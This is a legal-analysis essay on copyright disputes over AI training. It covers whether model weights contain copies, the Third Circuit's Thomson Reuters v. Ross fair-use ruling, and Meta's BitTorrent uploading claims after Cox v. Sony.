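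*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) discussed training in case the judges wanted to address it, though Szpunar warned that some of his views on it were provisional. He thought training involves reproducing protected works, and he treated the trained model separately from the copies made before and during training. He also considered whether EU law could protect works against training outside the EU, the problem that had forced Getty to drop most of its case.

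Most of Szpunar's recommendations concern copying that can occur when someone asks Gemini about the news. The system can fetch articles from the web and use them to write its answer, which he advised may infringe publishers' rights in certain circumstances. Because the article's text comes from a web page, a ruling on this point would not settle whether weights contain copies. Digital Policy Alert lists the case as still under deliberation. If the judges follow Szpunar, they will leave the training questions for another case.

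### Publishing the weights

If an American court held that Llama 3.1 70B contains a copy of *Harry Potter*, Meta would be much like a Napster user who listed a song, and everyone who downloaded the model would be like a user who downloaded the song. The artists' distribution theory in *Andersen* rests on the same reasoning.

If Llama's weights are legally a copy of Harry Potter, a firm that downloaded them to translate invoices would also have made a copy and would need its own defence, as Lemley and Cooper point out, even if it never prompted the model about the book. This is a harsher result than Napster's users faced, since they knew which songs they were downloading.

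Developers that publish their weights also lose the protection of output filters, because people who run a model on their own machines don't have to use them. A company that keeps its weights private, such as OpenAI, would still reproduce any memorised book when it moved the weights between data centres, but its customers would receive only filtered answers.

Meta could argue that it kept its own file and the downloader's computer created a new one, so it never transferred "ownership" of a copy, as the American distribution right requires for a sale or gift. But Napster users also kept their files while other users' computers created new ones, and the Ninth Circuit found distribution there. The dispute over whether merely offering a file counts as distribution would matter less here, because the claimant should have little trouble proving that someone downloaded a popular model.

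In the London ruling, Smith held that Stability AI had imported Stable Diffusion into the United Kingdom by making it available for download there, according to the law firm Paul Weiss. She also found that the company would have known, or had reason to know, if the model had been an infringing copy. Getty still lost on this claim because the weights were not a copy. If a later court found that they were, a developer could train in a country with permissive laws and still face a claim wherever people downloaded the model.

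### Orders to destroy a model

*The New York Times* asked the court to order the destruction of OpenAI's GPT models, arguing in part that they encode retrievable copies of its articles. Section 503 of the US Copyright Act allows a judge to order the destruction of infringing copies as part of a final judgment. It also covers the "articles by means of which such copies" may be reproduced, such as printing plates and master tapes. A model that output infringing text might qualify as such an article even if its weights were not themselves a copy, so a developer could win the argument about weights and still face a destruction order.

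A judge does not have to order destruction, and the same section allows "other reasonable disposition" of the copies. There would be strong reasons not to order it. A publisher can destroy one pirated title without touching its other stock, but a developer cannot simply delete one article from a model, because nobody knows which weights encode it. Destroying the whole model would also eliminate its lawful uses. Cooper and Grimmelmann note that the developer could retrain the model in a way that limits memorisation, though this may be anything from easy to impractical. Filters would cost less, but they would leave the copy in the model.

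An order to destroy the weights would also come too late if they had already been published, because the developer cannot recall files from other people's computers. It could stop offering the model, much as Napster could block a song in its index while users kept the copies they already had. Damages or a licence fee seem more likely than destruction in an ordinary case, and the threat of destruction would mainly give the copyright owner more leverage in negotiating them.

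### Copies that may still be fair use

Even if an American court found that weights contain copies, the developer could still claim fair use. In *Bartz*, Judge Alsup assumed that Anthropic's models held compressed copies of the authors' books but still ruled that the training was fair use.

Cooper and Grimmelmann draw an imperfect comparison with Google Books that helps show how far this protection might go. A company that keeps its weights private and filters the output resembles Google, which let readers see only snippets of its scans. A company that publishes weights containing a whole novel comes closer to handing out the scans, and Judge Leval's reasoning would help it much less.

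Meta could reasonably argue that publishing the weights does little market harm. Extracting *Harry Potter* from a model with 70 billion parameters is laborious, and anyone willing to break the law can find an ordinary e-book more easily. J. K. Rowling might therefore lose almost no sales, even if publication put millions of technical copies into circulation. The argument would be weaker if someone released a simple program for extracting books from the model. It would also be a weaker defense for a downloader who wanted the novel than for one who wanted help with invoices.

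OpenAI could not rely on fair use in Munich, because EU law has a list of specific exceptions instead. Once the judges had found that the weights contained the lyrics and that the exception for text and data mining did not cover them, OpenAI could not defend itself by showing that its models had a new purpose or that GEMA's members had lost no sales.

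## Thomson Reuters v. Ross and the first appeal ruling, 2025 to 2026

Ross Intelligence, a legal research start-up, copied thousands of case summaries from Thomson Reuters's legal database, Westlaw, to train a search tool. Users never saw the summaries, because the tool answered questions only with passages from court opinions, which anyone may copy. Keeping the summaries hidden was not enough to make the copying fair. Ross lost in February 2025 before Judge Stephanos Bibas in Delaware, and again on 29 September 2026 in the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania. Bibas counted the hidden copying in Ross's favour on one of the four fair use factors, but the appeals court did not.

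### How headnotes became training data

Westlaw places short summaries called headnotes above each opinion it publishes. Each headnote states one point of law and links to the matching passage. According to the appeals court's opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), Thomson Reuters's editors try to keep each headnote to 800 characters. They generally follow the language of the opinion they are summarizing, but the headnote has to make sense to someone who has not read that opinion.

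Three computer science students at the University of Toronto founded Ross so that lawyers could ask questions in plain language instead of searching by keyword. Ross had about ten million court opinions for its tool to search, but the tool had to learn which passages answered which questions. Ross hired LegalEase Solutions, which wrote about 25,000 training memos with a subcontractor. Each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The writers used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to write the questions.

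Suppose a headnote said that a landlord who accepts late rent gives up the right to evict the tenant for that delay. A memo writer could turn that sentence into a question, keeping most of its words. The "great" answer would usually be the passage Westlaw had linked to the headnote. Ross benefited from both the editors' wording and their choice of passage, though the finding of infringement rests on the wording.

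The ruling's figure of 2,830 headnotes comes from Ross's own expert, who said that the memo questions for them closely resembled the headnotes and differed significantly from the opinions. Bibas compared the texts himself and concluded that no reasonable juror could deny copying for 2,243 of them. On appeal, Ross did not contest the copying or its responsibility for what LegalEase and the subcontractor had done.

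Ross advertised its platform as a competitor to Westlaw, at similar prices. Its executives hoped customers would use it as a substitute for Westlaw, and some law firms switched. Ross closed the platform in 2021, blaming the cost of the lawsuit.

### Judge Bibas changes his mind

Bibas, an appeals judge sitting as a trial judge in the District of Delaware, first ruled on the dispute in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH et al v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2023). He largely refused to decide it without a trial. He thought *Sega* and *Connectix* might protect Ross if its system had only studied language patterns in the headnotes. He also left it to a jury to decide whether protecting "a creator or a copier" would better serve the public.

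On 11 February 2025 he reversed himself and ruled for Thomson Reuters on the 2,243 headnotes. According to the law firm FKKS, he relied on *Warhol* and found that Ross had used them commercially to build a competing research tool. He no longer thought the software cases applied. Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025) explains that the copying in those cases was necessary to innovate, for instance to find out what made programs compatible, but Ross's copying was not.

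Bibas ruled that Ross had the burden of proof on market harm and had not met it. Ross had not produced enough evidence that its product was no substitute for Westlaw, or that headnotes had no potential market as training data.

He found that the third factor, the amount copied, favored Ross because none of the headnotes had reached the public. This followed Judge Leval's approach in the Google case. The table shows how the two courts assessed each factor.

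| Factor | Bibas, February 2025 | Third Circuit, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and character | Against Ross: a commercial tool to compete with Westlaw | Against Ross: essentially the same purpose as Westlaw |
| Nature of the work | For Ross | Slightly for Ross: published and largely factual |
| Amount copied | For Ross: the public received no headnotes | Against Ross: it took more than it needed |
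| Effect on the market | Against Ross: harm to Westlaw and to a potential market for training data | Against Ross: a substitute in Westlaw's own market |

### Why hidden copying did not help on appeal

Ross's lawyers centered their appeal on the hidden copying. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*, they asked whether fair use protected an "internal use" of headnotes to train a search engine "that produced only non-infringing outputs".

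According to Brinsa's *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (2026), the appeals court accepted that Ross's use "arguably" differed slightly from Westlaw's. But Westlaw uses headnotes to help people find relevant law, and Ross used them to build a product with the same purpose. The court called Ross's use "minimally transformative, at best".

Judge Chhabria had also judged copying by its ultimate purpose, which helped Meta because people do not use Llama the way they use a novel. The same method hurt Ross because customers used its finished product for the same work as Westlaw. A developer therefore cannot assume that a court will treat training as a new purpose in itself.

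Whether Ross's use had a different purpose from Westlaw's depends largely on how broadly a court describes those purposes. They differ if described narrowly, since a headnote tells a lawyer what a court decided, while Ross used its memos to train a program to match passages to questions. A broader description that makes the purposes similar is easier to defend here than for most AI products, because Ross was openly trying to replace Westlaw.

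The court distinguished *Google Books* on the same ground. Google's search tool served a different purpose from the scanned books and could lead readers to buy them. Ross's tool was meant to replace Westlaw for lawyers.

#### Ease and necessity

The court distinguished the software cases, from *Sega* to *Oracle*, because Ross had no need to copy. Its contractors could have written their questions from the ten million free opinions Ross already had, but they used headnotes because that was quicker. The court wrote, "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying."

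This principle could hurt developers who copied books to avoid the inconvenience of buying or licensing them. But Ross had an unusually good alternative, because a contractor can write 25,000 questions from public court opinions. Judge Alsup found that training a language model would need hundreds of thousands of books, and developers can argue that no free collection of modern prose could replace them.

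The principle also does not necessarily require a developer to buy a licence whenever one is available. Accolade could have licensed Sega's system, but the Ninth Circuit still found its copying necessary. In *Ross*, the alternative was to use material that nobody owned, rather than to buy a licence.

#### The 0.08 per cent

Ross argued that it had taken only 0.08 per cent of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. This can't refer to the 2,243 headnotes in the ruling, which come to a tenth of that share:

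2,243 ÷ 28 million ≈ 0.008 per cent.

The larger figure seems to cover all the headnotes Ross used. In ROSS Intelligence's *Petition for Certification Under 28 U.S.C. § 1292(b)* (2025), which asked the appeals court to take the case, the company said it had trained on .076 per cent of more than 28 million headnotes:

0.076 per cent × 28 million ≈ 21,300.

Neither percentage would have helped Ross, because the court treated each headnote as a complete work. On that view, Ross had copied 2,243 works in full rather than a small part of one database. The court also held that Ross had taken more than it needed, since the opinions were free and its purpose was not transformative.

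Here the appeals court departed most clearly from Bibas, who had asked how much of the copied text the public received. Google could satisfy either approach because its search engine needed every page but showed readers only fragments. Ross had given readers none of the text it copied, but it could not prove that it needed the headnotes.

#### Harm from a product that contained no headnotes

The fourth factor favoured Thomson Reuters because Ross had used copies of the headnotes to help train a substitute for Westlaw. The threat to Westlaw came from that competing product rather than from the copies themselves, which lawyers could not read through Ross's platform.

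The ruling is in tension with Alsup's view that copyright does not protect authors from competing works. It gives some support to Chhabria's theory of market dilution, since the competing product did not have to contain the copied text. The support is limited because Chhabria was concerned with a flood of new books, while the Third Circuit was concerned with one company's attempt to replace another's service. The courts in *Sega* and *Connectix* had tolerated competition, but they had accepted the reason for the copying.

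Ross also argued that its copying would widen access to the law and that losing would hold back AI, but these arguments did not change the result. The court said that, if good faith still matters to fair use, Ross's conduct counted against the company. Ross had tried to enter Westlaw with an investor's login after learning that this broke the terms of use. One employee had posed as an independent lawyer when asking about an account, and another had used a student account while hiding his employer.

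### A public posting that was probably fair

Five months earlier, in April 2026, the same court, the Third Circuit, had found fair use likely in a case where the public could read everything that was copied. The standards organisation ASTM had sued UpCodes, which runs a website of building codes, for posting technical standards that governments had incorporated into law.

The reason for copying distinguishes the two cases better than the number of people who saw the copied text. UpCodes published whole standards and was likely to succeed, while Ross kept its copies inside a training process and lost. People consulted UpCodes to find out which rules bound them, and the standards had become part of those rules. Thomson Reuters's headnotes summarized the law, and Ross could have given people access to the law itself without copying the headnotes.

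### What the court decided about licences

The opinion's summary of its holding says that Ross aspired to be "a direct competitor" and used the headnotes "for a highly similar purpose". It does not mention licences. Some accounts describe a much broader ruling. For example, Mills (2026), in *Third Circuit Rules AI Training Fair Use Defeated by Emerging Licensing Markets*, says the court held that training is not fair use if a licensing market for the material exists or is emerging.

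Thomson Reuters' *Page Proof Brief for Plaintiffs-Appellees* (2025) claimed harm to the markets for training material and licences as well as to Westlaw. Mills quotes the court as finding that the market for licensing headnotes to train AI was "rapidly developing", and reports that the absence of licences to other companies did not disprove this. According to the opinion, Thomson Reuters had used headnotes to train its own AI search function, WestSearch Plus.

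At most, this makes lost licences another reason to find market harm, one of the four fair use factors. It does not mean that every emerging licensing market rules out fair use. Alsup and Chhabria had refused to count lost licence fees after finding that training was transformative. The Third Circuit had already decided that Ross's use was barely transformative, so counting a potential licensing market here does not require rejecting the two judges' reasoning.

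Mills also writes that the Third Circuit affirmed the ruling in *Bartz*. It could not have done so, because *Bartz* came from a California court whose appeals go to the Ninth Circuit.

### How far the ruling reaches

Ross's tool found existing passages and wrote nothing of its own. The judges stressed that the case did not concern generative AI and called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Thomson Reuters had encouraged this view by saying in its appeal brief that the dispute differed from others over AI training (Hughes, 2025, *Thomson Reuters blasts appeal in dispute over Westlaw copying*). The appeal also came before the lawsuit ended, and the judges upheld only a partial judgment.

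It is less obvious why the distinction between generative and other AI should matter. Bibas cautioned in 2025 that "only non-generative AI is before me today", but Sag complains that Bibas gave little guidance on what set it apart. Sag also faults him for not addressing the cases on plagiarism detection and book digitisation. Those precedents seem to fit Ross's tool better than they fit a chatbot, because the tool analysed text and gave users none of the wording it had learned from.

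A generative model is in some ways harder to defend than Ross's tool, because it can repeat memorised passages and write works that compete with those it trained on. But it is easier to defend in other ways, because people use a general chatbot for thousands of tasks that the original books and articles do not perform, while Ross's tool had one use, which Westlaw already served. The ruling is therefore a closer precedent for a company that trains a medical reference tool on a rival's medical reference articles than for one that trains a general model on novels.

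Direct competition probably matters more than whether the model generates text. If Ross had trained a generative model on headnotes to produce new headnotes for a rival database, the court's reasoning on purpose and market harm would apply at least as strongly. That reasoning would be much harder to apply if Ross had used the same copying to build a tool for translating contracts.

#### Opposing readings

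Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine and harmed fair use. Under that doctrine, copyright does not protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea, because protecting the words would give their owner control of the idea. The objection is somewhat persuasive for headnotes, because an editor who has to state a point of law accurately, briefly and close to the court's own language has little freedom in wording it.

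Bibas had compared the editor to a sculptor, who makes something original by choosing what to cut from a block of marble. The appeals court likewise found enough creativity in the editors' choice of which points mattered and how to express them. It left open whether copyright would protect a headnote that repeated an opinion word for word, because none of the 2,243 headnotes did. That limits the risk to people quoting the law, but someone who summarises an opinion independently may still write a sentence much like Westlaw's, and although that is not copying, proving the work was independent may be expensive.

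This dispute matters less for novels, because novelists have far more choice over their words. A higher court could reject copyright protection for headnotes without resolving the fair use question in other AI cases.

The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, draws the opposite lesson. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, thinks the court's reasoning threatens chatbot companies despite the differences in technology. Speight (2026), in *Why Thomson Reuters v Ross is no ‘ordinary copyright case’*, expects other plaintiffs and judges to reuse the court's approach to fair use. There are good grounds for these views on the first fair use factor, because a developer can no longer claim a new purpose just by showing that it copied works for training. The ruling is less helpful for showing that a general-purpose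 model has the same purpose as a particular book.

### The argument moves to OpenAI

Copyright lawyers expected parties in other AI lawsuits to test the decision almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. The most prominent of those lawsuits are the consolidated cases against OpenAI and Microsoft in New York, *In re OpenAI*. Authors in those cases object to OpenAI's training on their books, and *The New York Times* objects to the company's training on millions of articles.

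OpenAI answers that training is transformative and that its products do not replace those of news organisations. Both sides can draw on *Ross*. The newspaper can argue that a chatbot answering a question about current events serves the same purpose as a news article, even if it never quotes one. OpenAI can reply that Ross designed its product to replace Westlaw, whereas people also use ChatGPT to write code and plan meals. The newspaper can also point to evidence that GPT-4 can repeat its articles, an argument Thomson Reuters did not have because Ross's tool produced only public judicial opinions.

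The New York judge is bound by the Second Circuit's decisions, not the Third Circuit's. In *Google Books*, the Second Circuit gave weight to what the public receives, and in *Hachette* it found harm in free substitutes for books. Mills reported in late October that the cases directly testing generative AI were still in progress.

Before the appeals court ruled in *Ross*, Ross pointed it to a US Justice Department statement on AI. Thomson Reuters replied that the statement did not support a fair use defence, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*. The Department's views do not bind judges in that case or in New York.

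## Torrented books and the return of distribution claims, 2025 to 2026

The rulings on AI training dealt with copies that developers made for their own use. Meta also faces claims that it distributed pirated books to other people. It downloaded some of its books with BitTorrent, which uploads pieces of a file while downloading others. Judge Chhabria did not resolve these claims in June 2025 when he ruled that Meta's training was fair use. Meta has since admitted that it uploaded some data during its downloads, and it argues that this was also fair use. No court had ruled on that defence by the end of October 2026.

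### How BitTorrent copies a book

A Napster user received a whole song from one other user, while a BitTorrent user can receive pieces of a file from many people. Whoever first shares a file creates a torrent, a small index that lists the file's numbered pieces and a digital fingerprint for each. Another user opens the torrent in a program called a client, which finds people who have some of the pieces, downloads the pieces from them, checks each against its fingerprint and puts them in order. Once the client has a complete piece, it can send that piece to others, even before it has the whole file.

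Torrent clients tend to send more to users who send something back. In a suit against Meta over films, Judge Eumi Lee described this as a "tit-for-tat" system in which uploading brings faster downloads (*Order Denying Motion to Dismiss*, 2026). In the book cases against Meta, uploading during the download is called leeching, and uploading afterwards is called seeding.

Suppose *The Herd* is a 4-megabyte e-book that a torrent divides into 16 pieces of 256 kilobytes. A developer and eight other people download it at the same time. The developer's client sends pieces 1 and 2 to the first person, pieces 3 and 4 to the second, and so on. In total, it uploads as much data as the whole novel contains, but each person receives only an eighth of the book from it. They each get the other 14 pieces elsewhere, and all eight end up with complete copies.

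Shadow libraries often bundle many books into one torrent, so each piece of the torrent may be larger than a book. If 1,000 books of 4 megabytes each share a torrent with 16-megabyte pieces, a single piece holds at least three complete books.

### Whether offering a book is distributing it

The authors' direct claim is that Meta violated the distribution right by uploading their books. Such claims are often hard to prove because copyright owners can see that somebody is offering a file but not who has taken it. Record companies had this problem with KaZaA users and argued that making a song available was itself distribution. The Ninth Circuit's statement about Napster users who listed files seemed to support them. So did a 1997 Fourth Circuit ruling that a library distributes an unlawful copy by listing it in its catalogue and letting the public use it.

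Three trial judges took a narrower view in 2008. In *London-Sire Records v. Doe*, Nancy Gertner held in Massachusetts that an offer alone is not distribution, but that a jury may infer a transfer if the user has done everything needed for one. She also held that sending a file can be distribution even though the sender keeps the original. In *Atlantic v. Howell*, Neil Wake in Arizona regarded an offer as at most an attempt to distribute, which the Copyright Act does not prohibit. In *Capitol v. Thomas*, Michael Davis in Minnesota threw out a $222,000 verdict against Jammie Thomas because he had wrongly told the jury that making 24 songs available counted as distribution. But he accepted that downloads by the record companies' investigators could count. An appeals court restored the award in 2012 without deciding whether making songs available is distribution.

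On the narrower view, a developer whose client only announced that it had piece 7 of *The Herd* would not have distributed anything. Meta can't rely on that view alone, because it admitted in August 2026 that "some data was uploaded" while it was using BitTorrent. It made the admission in its answer to a separate class action in New York, according to PayAuthors' *Meta's answer in Hobbs v. Meta admits downloading LibGen* (2026). But Meta did not say which data, so an author may still have to show that her book was uploaded. Gertner's approach would help her by letting a jury infer the transfer.

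Judge Chhabria mentioned that Meta might have another defence, based on "the mechanics of torrenting", but did not explain it. The most likely version is that Meta sent each recipient only fragments and therefore never distributed a copy of any book. In the example, the developer could say that an eighth of an e-book file may not open. This argument is reasonable for one novel in its own torrent, though copyright also protects substantial parts of a work. It would not work for a bundle in which each piece contains whole books.

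The choice of rule could decide many claims, because nobody may be able to establish exactly which pieces a developer uploaded. Suppose that each of the 16 pieces of *The Herd* had an independent one-in-ten chance of going out. The chance that the developer uploaded at least one of them is

1 − 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 81 per cent.

The chance that the developer uploaded all 16 pieces is 0.1¹⁶, or one in ten quadrillion. Bartz could probably prove distribution if uploading any piece were enough, but almost certainly could not if she had to prove that the developer had sent the whole book.

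A contributory claim avoids this difficulty because it does not require that any single user got the whole book from the developer. The eight other users each made a complete copy of the novel, which infringes the reproduction right unless they have a defence, and the developer helped by supplying pieces. But the author must prove that the developer is responsible for what those users did, and the Supreme Court made that much harder in 2026.

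### The two routes to contributory liability after Cox

*Cox v. Sony* also concerned BitTorrent, which subscribers of the internet provider Cox had used to share music. *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) describes how Cox answered complaints with a 13-step policy that began with polite requests and ended with disconnection. Cox rarely disconnected anyone for infringement, but it disconnected hundreds of thousands of customers for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion. The Fourth Circuit rejected vicarious liability because subscribers paid the same flat fee whether or not they infringed. It upheld contributory liability because Cox had kept serving customers it expected to infringe again.

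On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for Cox. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a provider is contributorily liable only if it intended infringement. A copyright owner can prove intent by showing either that the provider actively encouraged infringement, as Grokster did, or that its service has no substantial lawful use, unlike the Betamax. Neither was true of Cox, which had discouraged infringement, though only weakly, and whose internet service has many lawful uses. Earlier decisions had accepted both routes, but Ochoa points out that the Court's holding that they are the only ones is new. Thomas justified the limit mainly by noting that the Copyright Act doesn't mention secondary liability and that patent law, which does, recognizes the same two forms of it.

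Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the limit unnecessary. She would have kept liability for aiding and abetting, under which a court can sometimes infer intent when someone acts knowing that the act is substantially certain to help an infringer. She thought Cox did not know enough, because it could link an infringement only to a household's connection, and the infringer might be any member of the family or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password. Congress had also shielded internet providers from liability if they dealt with repeat infringers, and she complained that the majority had made this protection pointless by leaving providers with no liability to be shielded from.

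#### What is left of the case against Napster

Napster was contributorily liable because it knew about specific infringing files and failed to remove them. Under a literal reading of *Cox*, that knowledge is not enough. The second route to liability would also be hard to use against Napster, because the Ninth Circuit accepted that its system could have lawful uses. A record company suing Napster today would have to look for evidence of inducement. Sean Parker's remark about pirated music shows what he knew, but it was private and so did not encourage anyone to infringe.

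Napster would probably still lose, because *Cox* did not change the law on vicarious liability, and the Ninth Circuit found that Napster could police its index and stood to profit from a larger supply of music. Ochoa expects copyright owners to turn to vicarious liability claims. He also criticises Thomas for ignoring the difference between a product and a service. Sony could not take back a Betamax, while a service provider has to decide whether to keep serving a customer it knows is infringing. This distinction fits Napster better than Cox, since Napster could see the file names on its own index.

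Some trial judges have already distinguished their cases from the ruling. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz (2026) reports on a photographer who said he had sent Twitter more than 100 notices about his pictures and that the company had done nothing. The judge let his claim proceed, reasoning that Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement. That distinction may not survive an appeal, because failing to act on a notice neither encourages infringement nor shows that a service lacks lawful uses.

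### Three claims against Meta

The plaintiffs in *Kadrey* asked in November 2024 to add a claim about uploading. Judge Chhabria agreed in January 2025 and ordered Meta to testify about seeding, according to PayAuthors' *Judge lets authors amend their complaint against Meta to add claims* (2026). He did not allow a contributory infringement claim until 25 March 2026, the same day as the *Cox* decision, in his *Order Granting Motion for Leave to File Fourth Amended Complaint* (2026). He called the plaintiffs' explanation for the delay "a bunch of doubletalk". He thought their lawyers had missed the claim until they saw it in a separate suit against Meta by the publisher Entrepreneur Media.

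Chhabria "reluctantly" let the authors add the contributory claim for the sake of other authors who might later join the case as a class. If a jury rejected the distribution claim, those other authors might lose the chance to bring a contributory claim, which he thought could be stronger. Meta would suffer little, since it had to defend itself against the same claim from Entrepreneur anyway. Chhabria then set out the three claims an author could bring.

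| Claim | Who infringes directly | Meta's main or likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Meta, by copying books to train its models | Fair use, which succeeded against the thirteen authors in 2025 |
| Distribution | Meta, by uploading books | The uploading was part of a fair use, or Meta sent only fragments |
| Contributory infringement | Other BitTorrent users, by copying books | The uploading was automatic, and Meta did not intend anyone to infringe |

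The two newer claims may also suit a class action better. Chhabria observed that market harm often depends on facts about a particular work, so authors would probably have to argue their training claims individually. Whether Meta uploaded a book has much less to do with how well that book sells. He will let the authors gather evidence about a class only if they get past summary judgment on distribution or contributory infringement.

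Ritti and Whitford (2026), in *Cox ruling in US clouds contributory infringement claims against AI companies*, expect Meta to argue that BitTorrent is a general-purpose tool with lawful uses and that any uploading was incidental. The authors suing Meta could reply that it knowingly exploited a system that depends on piracy, and that Cox only carried its subscribers' traffic, whereas Meta took part in the file-sharing.

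Much may depend on what a court regards as the service. BitTorrent as a whole has many lawful uses, but a piece of *The Herd* has little use except to assemble the complete work. A California judge faced a similar choice in May 2026, in a suit by authors who allege that the chipmaker NVIDIA's software for building language models included scripts that fetched the Pile, a dataset containing pirated books. NVIDIA pointed to the lawful uses of its software as a whole. The judge considered the scripts alone and, assuming the allegations were true, found it plausible that they had no lawful use, as Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz explain.

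Even so, a rule about products and services is awkward to apply to supplying a piece of a book, and Chhabria has not yet explained how he would do it. By 1 April he had refused to dismiss Entrepreneur's contributory claim, although Meta had notified him of *Cox* on the day it was decided. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Chhabria denies Meta's motion to dismiss Entrepreneur Media's contributory infringement claim* (2026) notes that his opinion did not cite *Cox* and dealt largely with what Meta knew. The opinion is therefore a poor guide to whether the authors can prove what Meta intended.

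### What Meta uploaded, and whether it had to

In February 2026 Meta said that any uploading was "part-and-parcel" of a fair use. Van der Sar reports in *Rightsholders Can't Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta's Seeding Defense* that the company described BitTorrent as more efficient and reliable than other methods, and as the only way to get the books in bulk from Anna's Archive. It called uploading "an inherent characteristic of the BitTorrent protocol".

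The plaintiffs want to show that uploading was a setting Meta could change. An engineer at Meta had written a script to prevent seeding but, apparently, not to stop uploads during the download. The script could help Meta on intent, because a company that tries to limit its uploads does not seem to want strangers to have the books. But it also shows that Meta had some control over its uploads, which raises the question of why Meta didn't stop the rest.

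In August, three publishers with related suits tried to answer that question by demanding records of how Meta's competitors OpenAI and Anthropic had configured their torrent clients since 2019. They argued that if either company had blocked uploads, then Meta had simply "declined to change" a setting. Anthropic's lawyers replied that torrent clients differ in their default settings and in how far they can suppress uploading "during and after a download". Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson, who handles disputes over evidence in these cases, rejected the demand in September because an expert could test the software directly.

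Anthropic's reply still weakens Meta's broadest argument. If some clients can suppress uploads during a download, then uploading is not inherent in BitTorrent, regardless of what Meta's client allowed. On 11 September Hixson ordered Meta to hand over the command histories of every server it had used for torrenting. These logs of what the operators typed may show the settings and the books involved.

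#### The testimony

Meta's designated witness on torrenting, James Beldock, testified on 28 August, and Meta published excerpts in October. According to PayAuthors' summary of the excerpts, *Meta's torrenting witness, now public* (2026), Meta had no policy on BitTorrent until 2025, when it began requiring a manager's approval. Meta does not know how much data it uploaded, and its expert will estimate the amount from server logs and Amazon cloud bills. Beldock said the engineers who ran the torrent scripts did not understand the upload settings and that any distribution was unintentional.

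If a jury believes him, this is a good answer to the contributory claim, which requires intent, but a much weaker answer to the direct claim, which does not. Even with an estimate of the total volume, the authors would still have to connect the uploads to particular books, since 100 gigabytes could contain parts of many books or the same few books many times.

Beldock also testified that in 2023 an engineer, Nikolay Bashlykov, downloaded about seven million LibGen files directly, without BitTorrent, while torrenting a different LibGen collection. The authors allege that Meta's legal worries about torrenting led at least one engineer to download millions of books this way, according to PayAuthors' *Authors ask for more time to question Meta's corporate witness on torrenting* (2026). The direct downloads suggest that Meta did not need BitTorrent for much of LibGen, but they do not show that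 it had an alternative for Anna's Archive.

The authors complained that Beldock could not say whether Meta had worried about distributing books when an employee torrented from LibGen, and they asked for three more hours with a witness. Meta replied that Beldock had been properly prepared and that many of the questions were "invitations to moralize".

#### The October orders and filings

Judge Hixson refused the extra time on 19 October but ordered Meta to answer other questions, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Meta to name everyone who decided to download LibGen* (2026). Meta must name the people who approved torrenting and those who decided whether or how to seed. It must also explain how it acquired nine terabytes of shadow-library data that it deleted in July 2023, and what it did with works it never used for training. That last answer could matter for the downloads as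 well as the uploads, because Chhabria excused the downloads on the understanding that they all served training. In a separate order, a judge refused to spare Mark Zuckerberg from testifying in four of the copyright cases, Law360's *Zuckerberg Must Sit For Deposition In AI Copyright Suits* reports.

In a joint filing on 27 October, the plaintiffs said that Stephen Roller, a former Meta researcher, had admitted torrenting Books3 and knowingly distributing it while he worked at Meta. Meta disputes this, saying that Roller did not know when he had downloaded the dataset and said he might have done so for himself or for another employer. Van der Sar reports both accounts in *Ex-Meta Researcher Torrented Pirated Books Dataset*. Roller had deleted his copy about a year earlier, which may make the dispute harder to resolve.

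The plaintiffs also said Meta still had not produced the command histories. Meta answered that it was searching its backups and had no reason to think anyone had deleted the files. Entrepreneur's case is due for trial in spring 2027. Several larger publishers, including Elsevier, Hachette and Macmillan, filed related suits in October.

### The film companies' case

Strike 3 Holdings and Counterlife Media, which own adult films, sued Meta in July 2025 after learning that it had torrented books. They allege that their films were torrented 157 times between 2018 and 2025 from 47 internet addresses belonging to Meta. Including other addresses that they say Meta secretly used, they count 6,008 such incidents involving at least 2,396 films. They believe Meta wanted the films to train video models. Meta denies this and has suggested that employees or visitors downloaded the films for personal use.

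Meta asked Judge Lee to dismiss the suit, arguing partly that the companies had not shown that any of its models had trained on their films. She refused on 11 June 2026. Plaintiffs who sue over copying during training must allege that the developer trained on their works. Here the alleged infringement was the torrenting itself, so what Meta did with the films afterwards did not matter. Meta did not dispute at this stage that uploading and downloading can each infringe.

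It was harder to establish who had done the torrenting. The film companies found that Meta's addresses and the alleged secret ones had downloaded files with the same word in their titles on the same day. In another instance, the addresses had torrented eight episodes of the comedy *Ted Lasso* out of order. Lee thought it reasonable to infer that an algorithm was collecting data for Meta. That inference is open to challenge, because the companies picked these matches from a large archive in which some coincidences would be likely, but Lee had to read their allegations favourably and leave questions about their method for later.

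She also let the companies pursue secondary liability in case Meta's employees were the direct infringers. Under *Cox*, Meta would not be liable just for supplying the employees with computers and an internet connection, but it could be liable for setting up an algorithm and servers for torrenting, because those would be active steps to encourage infringement.

For vicarious liability, Lee relied on *Napster*, where a larger music library had drawn users to the service. She reasoned that more and better training data would similarly draw customers to Meta's AI products. She rejected the companies' simpler argument that Meta benefited by saving licence fees. The comparison with Napster is a stretch, because Napster's users came for the infringing songs themselves, while Meta's customers would never receive the films. If other judges accept her reasoning, a developer could be vicariously liable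 for unlicensed training data that its customers never see.

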